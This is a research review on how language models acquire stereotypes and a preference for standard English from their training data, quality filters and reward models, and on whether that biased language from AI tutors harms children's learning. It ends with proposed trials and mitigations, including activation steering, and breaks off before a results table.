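Suppose "low-income" and "struggling" each appear in one passage in 1,000. By chance, they would appear together in one passage in a million. If they appear together in three passages in a million, their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the actual rate divided by the chance rate, is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If "gifted" is just as common as "struggling" but appears with "low-income" in only one passage in two million, the PMI of "gifted" and "low-income" is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.7. A model trained on this text will probably describe a low-income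 student as "struggling" more often than as "gifted".

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested whether real models pick up stereotypes in this way. They used small models whose developers had published copies saved at many points in training. They tested each copy on pairs of sentences, such as one that called Italians lazy and one that called them diligent. The bias score was the share of pairs in which the copy assigned the stereotype a higher probability. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was also learning basic language skills.

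The models tested preferred a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often in their training text, relative to chance. This correlation was absent before training and consistently present from training step 2,000, which makes the text a very plausible cause of the preference. But the test used single sentences, so it doesn't show that the same associations change how a model teaches.

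#### How much AAE do models read?

Very little of the training text is in AAE. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used software to look for it in 12 public collections of training text. In most of them, between about one in 560 and one in 14,000 documents were in AAE. In FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered for educational content, about one in 110,000 documents were.

These figures are rough. AAE speakers checked samples of the documents the software picked out and found features of AAE in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The software may also have missed some AAE.

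The AAE that does appear in models' training data often doesn't reflect how people speak. In C4, a large collection of such data, checkers judged 51% of the texts with AAE features unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were posts by companies imitating AAE in their marketing, and such texts often exaggerated its features. This might explain why the models that Sandoval and colleagues tested used more AAE features than real speakers did, though no one has tested that link.

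AAE is mostly spoken, so it is scarce online. Developers also filter out pages they consider low in quality, which seems to make AAE even scarcer in training data. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove AAE than standard English.

#### Whose school newspaper counts as good writing?

Filters can also favour the writing of richer students. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, an early LLM. The filter gave high scores to text that resembled Wikipedia, books and popular web articles. They applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers and compared the average scores of 968 schools.

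Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was small, but they add up. A doubling of local house prices added about one percentage point. A school's average score would be about seven points higher than that of an otherwise identical school if its area had house prices four times as high, 34 more college graduates per 100 adults and 42 more urban residents per 100 people.

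The filter also rewarded features that have little to do with good writing. Opinion articles with words such as "I" or "you" scored about five points lower, after allowing for topic and length. Opinion articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. The scores did not distinguish reliable news sites from unreliable ones. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and newer filters work differently, so these numbers don't describe current models, but they show how a developer can favour richer students' writing without using any information about income.

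The model's training data contained many sentences like "it didn't get any light" and few like Tiana's, so the model is more likely to use the standard wording when it restates her answer.

### Tuning on human preferences

After pre-training, developers tune the LLM to give answers that people like. They show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then often use these choices to train a reward model, which scores replies, and adjust the LLM so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The LLM can therefore pick up any habit in people's choices. If people tend to choose replies in standard English, the reward model may learn to score standard English higher, even if no one asked them to judge dialect.

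Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 models that can score replies in this way. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used software to turn the prompts and replies into AAE. On average, the models picked the better reply four percentage points less often in AAE. All 17 did worse, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

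The translation may have caused part of this drop. In one example, a user asks for a partner's phone PIN. The better reply is a polite refusal and the worse one is just "1234". One model ranked the refusal higher in standard English but ranked "1234" higher in the AAE version. The translation software had filled the refusal with odd spellings such as "deh device", while "1234" had no words to change, so the model may have ranked the refusal lower because of the spelling rather than the dialect.

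The models also gave standard English replies higher scores than the same replies in AAE, with effect sizes from d = 0.44 to 1.03. But the results were mixed for 2,365 texts that people had written in AAE, each paired with a standard English version. Six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher and two showed no detectable preference. These texts were mostly social media posts, which reward models don't normally score. So it is still unclear whether reward models disfavour AAE as people really write it.

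All the reward models preferred a reply in standard English, even when the prompt was in AAE. Many of the Black adults in Sandoval's survey wanted standard English from an AI, so the models' preference isn't necessarily harmful. It becomes a problem if the tutor also rewrites the child's words, as Tiana's tutor did. Mire and colleagues did not tune an LLM with the reward models, so the effect on a tutor's replies is inferred.

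#### Does tuning create stereotypes or hide them?

For stereotypes in general, tuning seems to matter less than pre-training. In Yahia and colleagues' study, bias scores stayed fairly stable through tuning, with small shifts for some groups. The researchers also looked inside the models. They added noise to the numbers that represented a word such as "Italy", which disrupted the stereotype, then restored the original numbers in one place at a time:

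share recovered = (preference after repair − preference with noise) ÷ (original preference − preference with noise)

If noise lowers a model's preference for the stereotype from 0.5 to 0.1, and repairing one place in the model raises it to 0.4, that place accounts for 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75% of the loss. The places that mattered were largely the same before and after tuning, so tuning mostly hadn't changed how these models produce stereotypes.

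Tuning can still change what a model writes when a group is named openly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research by Hofmann and colleagues in which prejudice against the dialect persisted in models whose open racial bias had fallen. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) offers a possible reason. Someone checking a model can easily see the problem if "Lakisha" gets a lower rating than "Emily" for the same text, but a lower rating for dialect may look like a fair judgement of the writing.

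### Inferring identity from a child's writing

A product can withhold a child's race and home language from the model, but the child's own writing may reveal them. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess from 5,592 school essays whether each writer was a native speaker of English. It gave a definite answer for about 99% of them. The paper describes its accuracy, which averaged 82% across the six topics, as high. But most of the students were native speakers, so a program that always answered "native" would usually have done better:

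| Essay topic | Non-native writers | GPT-4o's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "native" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | 26 of 875 | 86.8% | 97.0% |
| Mandatory extracurricular activities | 60 of 839 | 79.1% | 92.8% |
| Phones at school | 32 of 813 | 79.4% | 96.1% |
| Grades for extracurricular activities | 37 of 807 | 75.3% | 95.4% |
| Community service | 32 of 760 | 84.1% | 95.8% |
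| Distance learning | 374 of 1,498 | 86.2% | 75.0% |

The distance-learning essays show that GPT-4o can detect real clues to a writer's first language, but on the other topics it often mistook native speakers for non-native ones. Only 26 writers of the summer-project essays were non-native, yet GPT-4o was wrong about roughly 115. Even if it correctly identified all 26, about four in five of the students it called non-native were native speakers. A tutor that made the same mistake might give native speakers who write poorly the narrow grammar feedback that models give to English language learners (ELLs).

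GPT-4o was much more cautious about gender. It answered "uncertain" for 92% of the essays, and when it did guess, it was right 92% of the time. The researchers did not ask it to guess race or family income.

#### Do these inferences affect the reply?

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the essays from 1 to 6 in separate sessions. Among writers whose first language it had guessed correctly, its scores were on average 0.21 points further from the human scores for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Among the other writers, its scores were 0.04 points further from the human scores for native speakers.

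That fits the idea that recognising a non-native speaker biases the score, but doesn't prove it. The essays easiest to recognise as non-native may have more unusual grammar, which could make them harder to score even if the model infers nothing about the writer.

A model can also respond to clues about a person's identity without being asked to guess it. Kwako and Ormerod found information about students' backgrounds in the internal numbers of XLNet, a model they had trained only to score essays. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, all 19 models rated texts differently depending on their dialect.

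The best evidence that such internal information affects a model's output comes from an experiment in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, which measured how six models' internal numbers differed between AAE and standard English versions of the same text. Shifting those numbers in the AAE direction made the models more likely to continue AAE text in AAE. This shows that a model's internal record of dialect affects its choice of words, but not that the model has classified the writer as Black or predicts that she will do worse.

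Tiana's "ain't get no light" could therefore make the model less accurate or trigger associations with people who tend to write that way. The warm "Great job!" resembles the feedback that models gave to students labelled Black, but we can't tell from a single reply which of these happened, if either did.

### Product design

A product can also give the model information about a child's background directly. According to Tan and colleagues, most adaptive learning systems personalise teaching using a student's progress and current knowledge, but some add gender, language background, cultural factors or motivation. Technology companies can also access databases that link test scores, attendance and discipline records to race and family income.

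Suppose Tiana's tutor receives the line "Grade 5, reading level 5.2, low-income" and the instruction "Adapt your reply to this student's needs." The grade and reading level can help the model choose suitable words. Her family's income doesn't show whether she understands plants, but the instruction implies that everything in the profile is relevant. The model may then treat "low-income" as evidence that she needs an easier explanation, and tell her the next idea instead of asking her for it.

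Matched audits provide experimental evidence that such a label can change the reply. The school counselling study by Adamczyk and colleagues suggests that labels affect replies most when the model has little other information.

It is less clear how much the instruction to personalise contributes. The Stanford researchers and Weissburg's team both asked for replies that suited the student, and neither tested the same labels without that request. A simple experiment would compare four prompts: one with both the label and the instruction, one with only the label, one with only the instruction, and one with neither. If the label changed the reply only when the instruction was present, the product's designers would be responsible for much of the bias, even if the underlying associations came from the training text.

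### Why do different companies' models have similar biases?

Models from several companies give more praise to students labelled Black, simplify explanations for students labelled poor, and prefer standard English. These patterns may well have shared causes, because the models have a lot in common. In all but two of the collections of training text that Deas and colleagues examined, at least 78% of the documents came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

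Developers also reuse each other's models and preference data. At least six of the 17 models that Mire and colleagues tested were trained on versions of UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences. Ten of the 17 started from versions of two LLMs, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Agreement among these models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 17 separately built models would be.

But similar biases don't prove that models learned from the same data. Two companies could train models on completely different web pages and still end up with the same stereotypes, because the people who wrote those pages hold them. Tests can also make models look similarly biased. If software turns every question into clumsy AAE, all the models may do worse just because the wording is clumsy. The largest companies keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders can't check how much of it overlaps.

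Experiments can separate some of these explanations. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their mix of pre-training text. The models had broadly similar patterns of bias, which suggests that the stereotypes are spread widely through English web text. Removing a single source had unpredictable effects. Removing text from the discussion site Reddit reduced gender bias on both of the study's tests, but it increased racial bias on one and reduced it on the other.

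*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes how to separate the effects of pre-training from those of later tuning. Researchers tune two different pre-trained models on the same data, then tune one pre-trained model on two different sets of data. Pre-training is the main cause of a bias if models with the same pre-training show similar bias, and tuning is the main cause if models with the same tuning data do. The paper studies errors of reasoning rather than social bias, and concludes that these errors originate in pre-training and are then modified by tuning. The same design would work for tutoring if researchers asked each model to comment on the same essays under different student labels.

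## Does biased language from AI harm children's learning?

It may do, but the evidence is mostly indirect, because matched audits measure what models write and few studies measure what children learn.

Fesler and colleagues found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among the more than 800 in their Stanford review, meaning the study's design could show that the AI caused the result. None of the 20 was a high-quality study of students in US schools. Much of the research they reviewed tested adults, took place outside the United States or lasted a single session. They described the effect of AI on educational equity as "largely unexamined".

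The case for harm therefore relies on older research about people. A stereotyped story might make a child anxious about confirming the stereotype. A tutor that sets low expectations for a child might not teach the child much. A tutor might also give praise instead of criticism that the child needs, or discourage the child from reading by correcting the child's dialect.

### Stereotype threat

Stereotype threat is the proposed drop in performance when people fear confirming a stereotype about their group. Steele and Aronson (1995) introduced the idea with experiments on African American students, who did worse on a difficult test when the situation made the stereotype about their intelligence relevant. Steele (1997) extended the theory to women and argued that the threat can also lead students to stop caring about school.

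The researchers who found that LLMs usually made Maria the struggling student linked such stories to this theory. A Latina girl who has read several of them might worry during a science test about confirming the stereotype.

Large studies of girls and mathematics have cast doubt on the theory. In *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) tested 2,064 Dutch pupils, most of them aged 13 or 14. They told half the pupils that boys and girls had scored differently on the test in the past, and the other half that both had done equally well. They published their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose the analysis with the most striking result. *Registered Replication Report* covers eight repeats of a 2005 experiment by Johns, Schmader and Martens, also following a plan set in advance.

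Shewach, Sackett and Quint (2019), in *Stereotype Threat Effects in Settings With Features Likely Versus Unlikely*, pooled earlier studies and looked separately at those with conditions that could occur in a real, high-stakes test. In this table, a negative effect means that people did worse under threat:

| Evidence | People | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Johns, Schmader and Martens, original experiment | 45 women | −0.82 |
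| Eight repeats of that experiment | 822 women | −0.006 |
| Flore and colleagues | 1,036 girls | −0.05 |
| Shewach and colleagues, realistic conditions | 3,532 people from several groups | −0.14 |

The average effect in earlier experiments with schoolgirls was −0.22. Flore and colleagues' margin of error runs from −0.18 to 0.07, so an effect that large is unlikely among the Dutch girls.

Publication bias probably explains much of the difference between old and new results. With 45 women split into two groups, an effect has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, nearly all the small studies they print will report large effects, even if the true effect is tiny. *Protocol for a meta-analysis of stereotype threat in African Americans* (Warne and Larsen, 2024) cites simulations in which moderate publication bias made an effect of zero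 look like 0.30 or more, which is larger than the average effect of about 0.20 that supporters of the theory estimate.

Some researchers had argued that asking for students' gender after a test instead of before it would raise girls' scores. Inglis and O’Hagan (2022), in *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment*, tested this in a British mathematics competition for schools and found no evidence that it helped.

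#### Black students

These results may not apply to Black children, who face a different stereotype. Wasserberg (2014), in *Stereotype Threat Effects on African American Children in an Urban Elementary School*, gave 198 African American children a reading test. Describing the test as a measure of their ability lowered the scores of children who knew about racial stereotypes but not of those who didn't. *Stereotype threat effects on African American and Latina/o Elementary students tested together* reports a similar experiment with 81 pupils in Miami, in which the description hurt African American children's performance but not Latino children's.

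Both studies are small enough to have the same problem as the early research on women. They are still relevant to reading tutors, because a tutor that also tests children may say something like "This will show how well you can read." If the results are right, that sentence could hurt some Black children even though the tutor says it to everyone.

By contrast, *The effect of stereotypes on black college test scores* (Alston, Darity and colleagues, 2022) used the procedure of earlier experiments to test students at a historically Black university and found no effect on performance. Students there may feel less threatened by the stereotype than Black students elsewhere, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

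The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005* should provide much better evidence. This network of laboratories planned to test about 2,700 Black college students at 27 American sites, using three procedures meant to increase stereotype threat and three meant to reduce it. Even a clear result might not apply to eight-year-olds, because the participants are so much older.

#### The case for the theory

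The psychologist Mary Murphy, who co-authored the planned study, still defends the theory. In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, she argues that the threat lowers scores only when a person is worried about the stereotype, the test matters to them and the questions are at the limit of their ability. She says many failed replications did not meet these conditions. She also cites a forthcoming analysis in which the effect on women's mathematics scores has faded as stereotypes about women have weakened, while the effect on Black people's scores has persisted.

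The Dutch results partly fit her argument. Only a small minority of the girls said boys were better at mathematics, so many may not have felt threatened. But a theory with this many conditions is hard to test, because a critic can always find one that a failed experiment didn't meet.

Programmes designed to counter stereotype threat seem to work, which is another argument for the theory. *Effectiveness of stereotype threat interventions* (2021) combines 181 experiments and finds an average benefit of d = 0.44. Warne and Larsen note that the benefit was about half as large outside the laboratory. Some of these programmes try to make students more resilient, which could raise scores whether or not stereotype threat was holding them back.

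Even if Murphy is right, biased language from a tutoring AI would seldom lower a child's performance in the moment, since most tutoring is practice with little at stake. Biased feedback is even less likely to have this effect, because a child who sees only one set of comments can't tell that another child would have got different ones. Stereotyped stories are more likely to have it, because the child can see the stereotype. They might also affect things a test doesn't measure, such as whether a girl still wants to study science in three years.

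### Low expectations

Teacher expectations are a closer match for what the audits found. A model that gives a low-income student a simpler explanation is acting like a teacher who expects less of that student, which can do harm even if the student doesn't notice.

The idea became famous in 1968, when Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, in fact picked at random, had unusual potential. By the end of the year, those pupils had gained more on a test than their classmates. Rosenthal then failed to repeat the result at another school. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (Hill and Jones, 2021) cites a review in which only slightly over a third of the replications found a significant effect.

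Hill and Jones used records from North Carolina, where teachers had to judge each pupil's mastery of a subject on a four-level scale. Simply comparing those judgements with test scores would prove nothing, because teachers expect more of pupils who really are stronger. So the researchers worked in three steps:

1. They estimated how optimistic each teacher was, using only that teacher's judgements in other years.
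2. They followed the same children as they moved between more and less optimistic teachers.
3. They checked whether the children's scores on statewide multiple-choice tests rose and fell with the teacher's optimism.

When a teacher's expectation was one level higher, it raised a child's score by about 0.07 standard deviations. A fall of that size would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. The researchers found that a teacher's optimism had no effect on the scores of children who would not meet that teacher until a later year, which makes it more believable that the expectations themselves caused the gains.

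The gains generally didn't last into later years, except among children who had the same teacher two years running. For them, high expectations in the first year had an even larger effect on scores in the second year. This could matter for a tutoring AI that keeps the same profile of a child for several years.

*Teacher Expectations*, a book chapter that reviews studies of ordinary classrooms, calls the effects of teachers' expectations "weak, fragile, and fleeting". Most were between 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale similar to a correlation, and the average was 0.07 when larger studies counted for more. Smaller studies found larger effects, which suggests publication bias here too. But the chapter reports unusually large effects for students who faced stigma because of race, class or low achievement, the students a biased tutor would be most likely to underestimate.

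Hill and Jones also describe a study by Carlana (2019), in which teachers with stronger unconscious gender stereotypes widened the usual achievement gaps between boys and girls in their classes. This is probably the closest human parallel to a biased tutor.

#### How expectations might reach a child through AI

Rosenthal proposed that when teachers expect more of pupils, they are warmer towards them, give them more feedback about their work, set them more challenging material and offer them more chances to respond. A later analysis, which Hill and Jones summarise, linked all four behaviours to achievement, and the links were strongest for warmth and challenging material.

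That makes simplified explanations the most worrying result from the audits, because a child who gets them also gets less challenging material. The Stanford team's findings on essay feedback are harder to interpret. Students labelled Black got warmer comments, which in Rosenthal's scheme are a sign of high teacher expectations, but they also got fewer comments on evidence, which is a sign of low ones. Research on expectations gives no basis for predicting which would matter more.

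It is also unclear whether an AI tutor influences a child as much as a teacher does. A child spends all year with a teacher and may want to please them. The same child may use an AI tutor for 20 minutes a week, and can ask for a harder explanation if the first is too easy. But a teacher can notice that a pupil is bored, while an AI tutor that relies on a profile of the pupil may keep simplifying its explanations.

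### Praise without criticism

If a tutor tells one student that her argument needs evidence and another that her story is powerful, only the first has been told how to improve her essay. If this continues over a year of essays, the second student could end up a weaker writer while believing she is doing well.

But praise might also help. A student who gets only corrections may stop revising, and the link between warmth and achievement suggests that tone matters. Hill and Jones describe research by Gentrup and colleagues (2020) in which teachers gave more performance feedback to pupils they expected too much of. The researchers could not confirm that expectations affected achievement through this extra feedback.

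A teacher can be both warm and critical. In a reply beneath Murphy's article, a researcher who worked on the early stereotype threat experiments quotes Steele's 1992 proposal that schools should "see value and promise in black students" and act accordingly. For an essay, that could mean criticizing the work fully while telling the student clearly that they can meet a high standard. By this measure, the models' feedback to students labelled Black was encouraging but included too little criticism.

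Researchers could test the effect of the models' feedback fairly cheaply. They would ask pupils to write an essay, have a model comment on each essay twice, under a different label each time, and randomly choose which set of comments each pupil receives. The pupils would revise their essays, and teachers who didn't know which comments a pupil had seen would mark both drafts. A later essay, written without feedback, would show whether the pupils had learned something or had only followed instructions.

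### Treating dialect as a mistake

Buddemeyer and colleagues proposed that AI language can harm learners, citing evidence that treating one variety of English as the correct one can lower the achievement of marginalised students. They thought it could also reduce engagement, motivation and confidence, but called such harms "under-explored" in education research.

A link between dialect and reading scores is not enough to show this, because of confounding. Confounding happens when a third factor affects both of the things being compared. Suppose a district has two schools with 100 pupils each:

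| School | Dialect speakers | Other pupils | Average reading score of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly funded | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Well funded | 20 | 80 | 60 |

Within each school, dialect makes no difference to reading scores. But across the district, dialect speakers average 44 and other pupils average 56. A researcher who ignored school funding might blame dialect for the whole 12-point gap.

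Even a perfect adjustment for funding would not show why dialect speakers might read less well. The books may be in a less familiar variety of English, teachers may correct the children's speech, or the test may mark their pronunciation as wrong. Only the correction and the test scoring treat dialect as a mistake. To isolate the effect of correction, researchers would have to compare similar dialect speakers, some whose tutors correct their dialect and others whose tutors don't.

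In one experiment, children reasoned better about science after hearing it in African American English, which suggests that dialect can affect learning. But the experiment varied the speaker's dialect and didn't correct the children's own, so it doesn't measure whether correction harms learning. Correction might also help pupils, since they need standard English for many tests.

A reading tutor could also do harm in a simpler way, by taking up a child's reading time, regardless of how she feels about it. Suppose the tutor wrongly stops a girl three times for every minute she reads, and each interruption takes ten seconds. She then spends a third of her session practising words she has already read correctly. In a 15-minute session, she reads for only ten minutes, while a child who is never wrongly stopped reads for all 15. Researchers could calculate this loss from recordings of a tutor already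 in use, but they would need a reading test to find out how much it matters.

### Does biased writing help change what students write?

At least one experiment has tested whether bias passes from a language model to the people using it. Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, studied 231 students writing reviews of business plans in German. They recruited 179 of them online and asked each to review the same plan. One group wrote without help, while in the other three a language model repeatedly suggested the next sentence, which the writer could accept by pressing a key. The other 52 students, from a university course, got general writing advice from an older kind of system.

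The researchers measured gender bias by checking which words appeared near male and female words:

bias of a word = log(how often it appears near male words ÷ how often it appears near female words)

A positive score means that the word appears more often near male words. Averaging the scores of the words in a review gives a score for the whole review. These are the results for the people recruited online:

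| Source of suggestions | Writers | Average bias score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 | 50 | −0.10 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3 | 44 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45 | −0.06 | 0.59 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Wambsganss and colleagues were optimistic about using such tools in classrooms. But their result is weak evidence that biased language is harmless, because the suggestions contained no measurable gender bias for the writers to copy.

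This is partly because the business plan was about ski instruction, which gave the models little reason to mention men or women. But one test of GPT-2's internal word associations found that it linked careers much more closely with male names than with female ones, at 1.57 on a scale from −2 to 2. So a model can contain a stereotype that doesn't show up in a particular task. The same model might have written differently about nurses and surgeons, and the researchers say a medical case could have given a different result.

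The bias score could also miss stereotypes. If a review linked "leader" with men and "caring" with women, the two words' scores would have opposite signs and could average to zero. Each group also had only about 45 writers, so the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about d = 0.6 or larger.

The participants were adults, and the study measured what they wrote, not what they learned. Its method is still useful because it checks for bias inside the model, in the model's suggestions and in the finished text. Someone who checked only the finished text might have concluded that the writers had resisted biased suggestions.

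### How often do children use AI tutors?

An AI tutor's biased language can harm only the children who use the tutor, and many children barely use the ones their schools provide. In LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (2026), Susanna Loeb, who runs a Stanford centre for research on tutoring, says that researchers' "biggest finding is that the take-up is very low".

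Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a study of Goblins, a mathematics tutor available to 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona during the 2025–26 school year. Half of them solved at least two problems a week with it, but only 6% used it for at least half an hour a week. She compares this with the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about one student in 20 uses educational software as much as its makers recommend.

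When few pupils use a biased tutor regularly, the average harm across all pupils can be small even if those few are harmed much more. Suppose the tutor lowers regular users' scores by 0.10 standard deviations, 6% of pupils use it regularly, and it has no effect on the others. The average loss would be 0.006 standard deviations, which no school would notice in its results.

Low use of tutors is only partly reassuring, because many more children use general chatbots for schoolwork or read worksheets that a teacher made with AI. Bias may also contribute to low use, since children may give up on software that keeps getting their speech wrong. LA School Report describes a mother who felt that the reading tutor Amira misidentified her daughter's difficulty. When the girl stumbled over the word "usually", Amira had her spend time defining it, although she knew what it meant. Nothing suggests that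 bias caused this mistake, but mistakes like it can make a family lose trust in a tutor.

### Could underserved children still benefit?

A biased tutor can be better than no tutor. Suppose a tutor raises the scores of well-off pupils by 0.11 standard deviations but, because it gives poorer pupils easier work, raises theirs by only 0.06. Both groups gain, but the gap between them grows by 0.05. Whether the tutor harms the poorer pupils depends on whether they would otherwise have had an unbiased tutor or none.

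AI tutoring shows some signs of benefit. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week with Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. This doesn't prove that the tutor caused the difference, since more motivated pupils may have used it more. According to Barshay, Goblins seemed to reach English language learners (ELLs) and pupils with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Jing Liu, the director of the centre behind the study, suspects this was because pupils could talk to it aloud. It also understood Spanish and six other languages.

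In their review, Fesler and colleagues found that AI tools improved students' mathematics practice, programming and writing while students had access to them, but results were mixed once students had to work without AI. They suggest that good tutoring tools could narrow achievement gaps if poorer districts can afford versions made for education. They also found tools that guide students through their reasoning more promising than tools that give direct answers. If a tutor guides well-off students but gives poorer students the answers, the poorer students may do just as well during practice and then fall behind on the test.

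AI help can also make results worse for everyone. In the other study that Barshay describes, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 university professors to add an AI assistant to their courses. The assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades. These were college students, but the result is a reason not to assume that an unbiased tutor would always help.

### An experiment that could settle the question

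The best test would be a randomised trial of a tutor that already receives information about pupils' backgrounds. Income is the obvious label to start with, because models have responded to it more consistently than to most others. The researchers would randomly assign pupils from low-income families to one of three groups:

- the tutor as it is, with "low-income" in the pupil's profile
- the same tutor without that label
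- the school's usual teaching, with no AI tutor

Comparing the first two groups would show how much the label harms these pupils. Comparing the first and third would show whether even the biased tutor is better than none. No child would get a worse tutor than the one the school already uses, which avoids the ethical problem of making a tutor biased on purpose.

The main outcome should be a test that pupils take without AI at the end of the school year, and another a year later to see whether any difference lasts. The researchers should record which courses the pupils choose, in case the bias affects their ambitions more than their scores. They should also compare what the two versions of the tutor wrote. If the label didn't change the language, equal test scores would not be evidence about the effect of biased language, which was the problem with the German writing study.

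The trial would have to be large. If the label does as much damage as a teacher whose expectations are one level lower, the effect will be about 0.07 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual one-in-20 threshold, the number of pupils needed is roughly:

pupils per group = 15.7 ÷ (effect size)² = 15.7 ÷ 0.07² ≈ 3,200

Taking account of pupils' earlier test scores could halve this, to about 1,600 per group or 4,800 in total, if those scores have a correlation of about 0.7 with the final ones. The software should assign individual pupils at random, not whole classes. Pupils in the same class tend to have similar scores, so each extra classmate adds less information. Flore and colleagues planned for this with a standard formula:

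design effect = 1 + (similarity within classes) × (class size − 1) = 1 + 0.10 × 24 = 3.4

A trial that assigned whole classes of 25 would therefore need 3.4 times as many pupils.

Low use would be an even bigger problem. If only a quarter of the pupils used the tutor, the average effect would be a quarter as large, and the trial would need 16 times as many pupils to detect it. The tutor should therefore be part of scheduled lessons. With regular use and 1,600 pupils in each group, a result of zero would rule out the label causing an average loss of more than about 0.05 standard deviations.

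## What reduces the bias, and what does not?

Leaving identity labels out of the prompt is the easiest and most dependable way to reduce the bias that matched audits find. It helps much less when a child's name or dialect gives the model similar information. Researchers have also weakened models' preference for standard English by changing the numbers inside them, but they tested this on social media posts, not on teaching. There is less evidence that telling a model to be fair or having it check for bias helps.

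### Withholding identity labels

A label can't change a reply if the product never sends it to the model. In the Stanford experiment on essay feedback, the words linked to the English language learner (ELL) label were much less common when the prompt had no label.

Withholding labels makes feedback more equal but not necessarily better. If a product removes every label, all children get the default feedback, which in that experiment was closer to the feedback for "low-achieving" students than for "high-achieving" ones. The developer may still need to improve the default feedback.

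Some labels also carry useful information. A girl who is new to English may need the word "denominator" explained, and a boy with dyslexia may need short paragraphs. A product can still meet these needs if it replaces the label with an instruction to the model, such as "Explain unfamiliar words" or "Use short paragraphs". A teacher can remove the instruction when the child no longer needs it. Family income can usually be left out without adding an instruction in its place.

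The model also needs more relevant information about the student. In the school counselling audit, the income bias shrank when the description included grades and attendance. A tutor could similarly receive a child's last ten answers instead of a profile.

Implicit cues are harder to remove. Software can replace "Lakisha" with "the student", but the name of a school may still suggest income, and a child's dialect is part of how they write. A product could translate African American English (AAE) into standard English before the model reads it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites such a system and criticizes it for erasing the dialect. Translation can also lose meaning, such as the habitual sense of "He be working".

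A developer still needs some identity data to find out whether its product is biased. UPchieve could compare AI scores by race only because students had reported their race in a survey. A developer can store such data separately and never pass it to the model.

### Instructions to be fair

Adding "Treat all students equally" to a tutor's instructions takes almost no effort, but a model replying to a low-income child can't compare its reply with the one it would have written to an affluent child.

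UPchieve gave a more specific instruction when it had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus score tutoring transcripts, telling them to consider only mathematics and problem-solving and to avoid bias related to eloquence or interpersonal skills. The models' explanations still often discussed "professionalism", "engagement" or "communication". UPchieve's staff did not report how often this happened or compare the results with those from a prompt that lacked the instruction, so the instruction may have reduced the bias without eliminating it. Newer models may follow it more closely.

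In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, researchers told six models to treat AAE and standard English as "semantically equivalent dialects" and to judge only by meaning. This reduced bias less than changing the models' internal numbers did. But the instruction suited the task poorly, because the models had to choose between an AAE ending and a standard one with the same meaning, and judging by meaning gave them no reason to match the writer's dialect.

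The researchers also tried asking the models for the most stylistically consistent ending instead of the best one. After an AAE beginning, Phi-3 then chose the AAE ending 37.3% of the time, up from 30.4%, while Phi-4's rate fell from 40.1% to 37.3%.

Instructions about specific behaviour may work better than instructions about fairness. An instruction such as "Ask one question before you explain" applies to every child, and a developer can easily check whether the tutor follows it. UPchieve recommends breaking an assessment into smaller questions, such as which skills a problem requires and what evidence the student gave of having them. It used a set of such measures in a product that predicts students' test results, but has not reported how much each one reduced bias.

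### Changing the model's internal numbers

An LLM passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers that represent a token into new ones. Activation steering means adding something to these numbers while the model runs. The method in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* makes a model more likely to continue AAE in AAE. It has four steps:

1. Give the model the beginnings of 7,000 posts in both AAE and standard English, and record its numbers at each layer.
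2. Subtract the standard English numbers from the AAE numbers, average the differences, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a "dialect direction" for each layer.
3. Add noise to the AAE features in 1,200 other sentences, then restore the original numbers in one layer at a time. Keep the four layers where this does most to shift the model towards AAE endings.
4. Add the dialect direction at those four layers whenever the model runs, giving more weight to the layers that mattered most.

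The last step uses this formula:

new numbers = old numbers + strength × layer weight × dialect direction

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) for AAE and (2, 6) for standard English. The difference is (3, −4), which has a length of 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the dialect direction, (0.6, −0.8). With a strength of 1 and a layer weight of 0.4, steering adds 0.24 to the first number and subtracts 0.32 from the second.

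The researchers compared steering with fine-tuning, in which they trained the models further on posts whose beginnings and endings were in the same dialect. This is how often each model chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning, in a test on 2,000 other posts:

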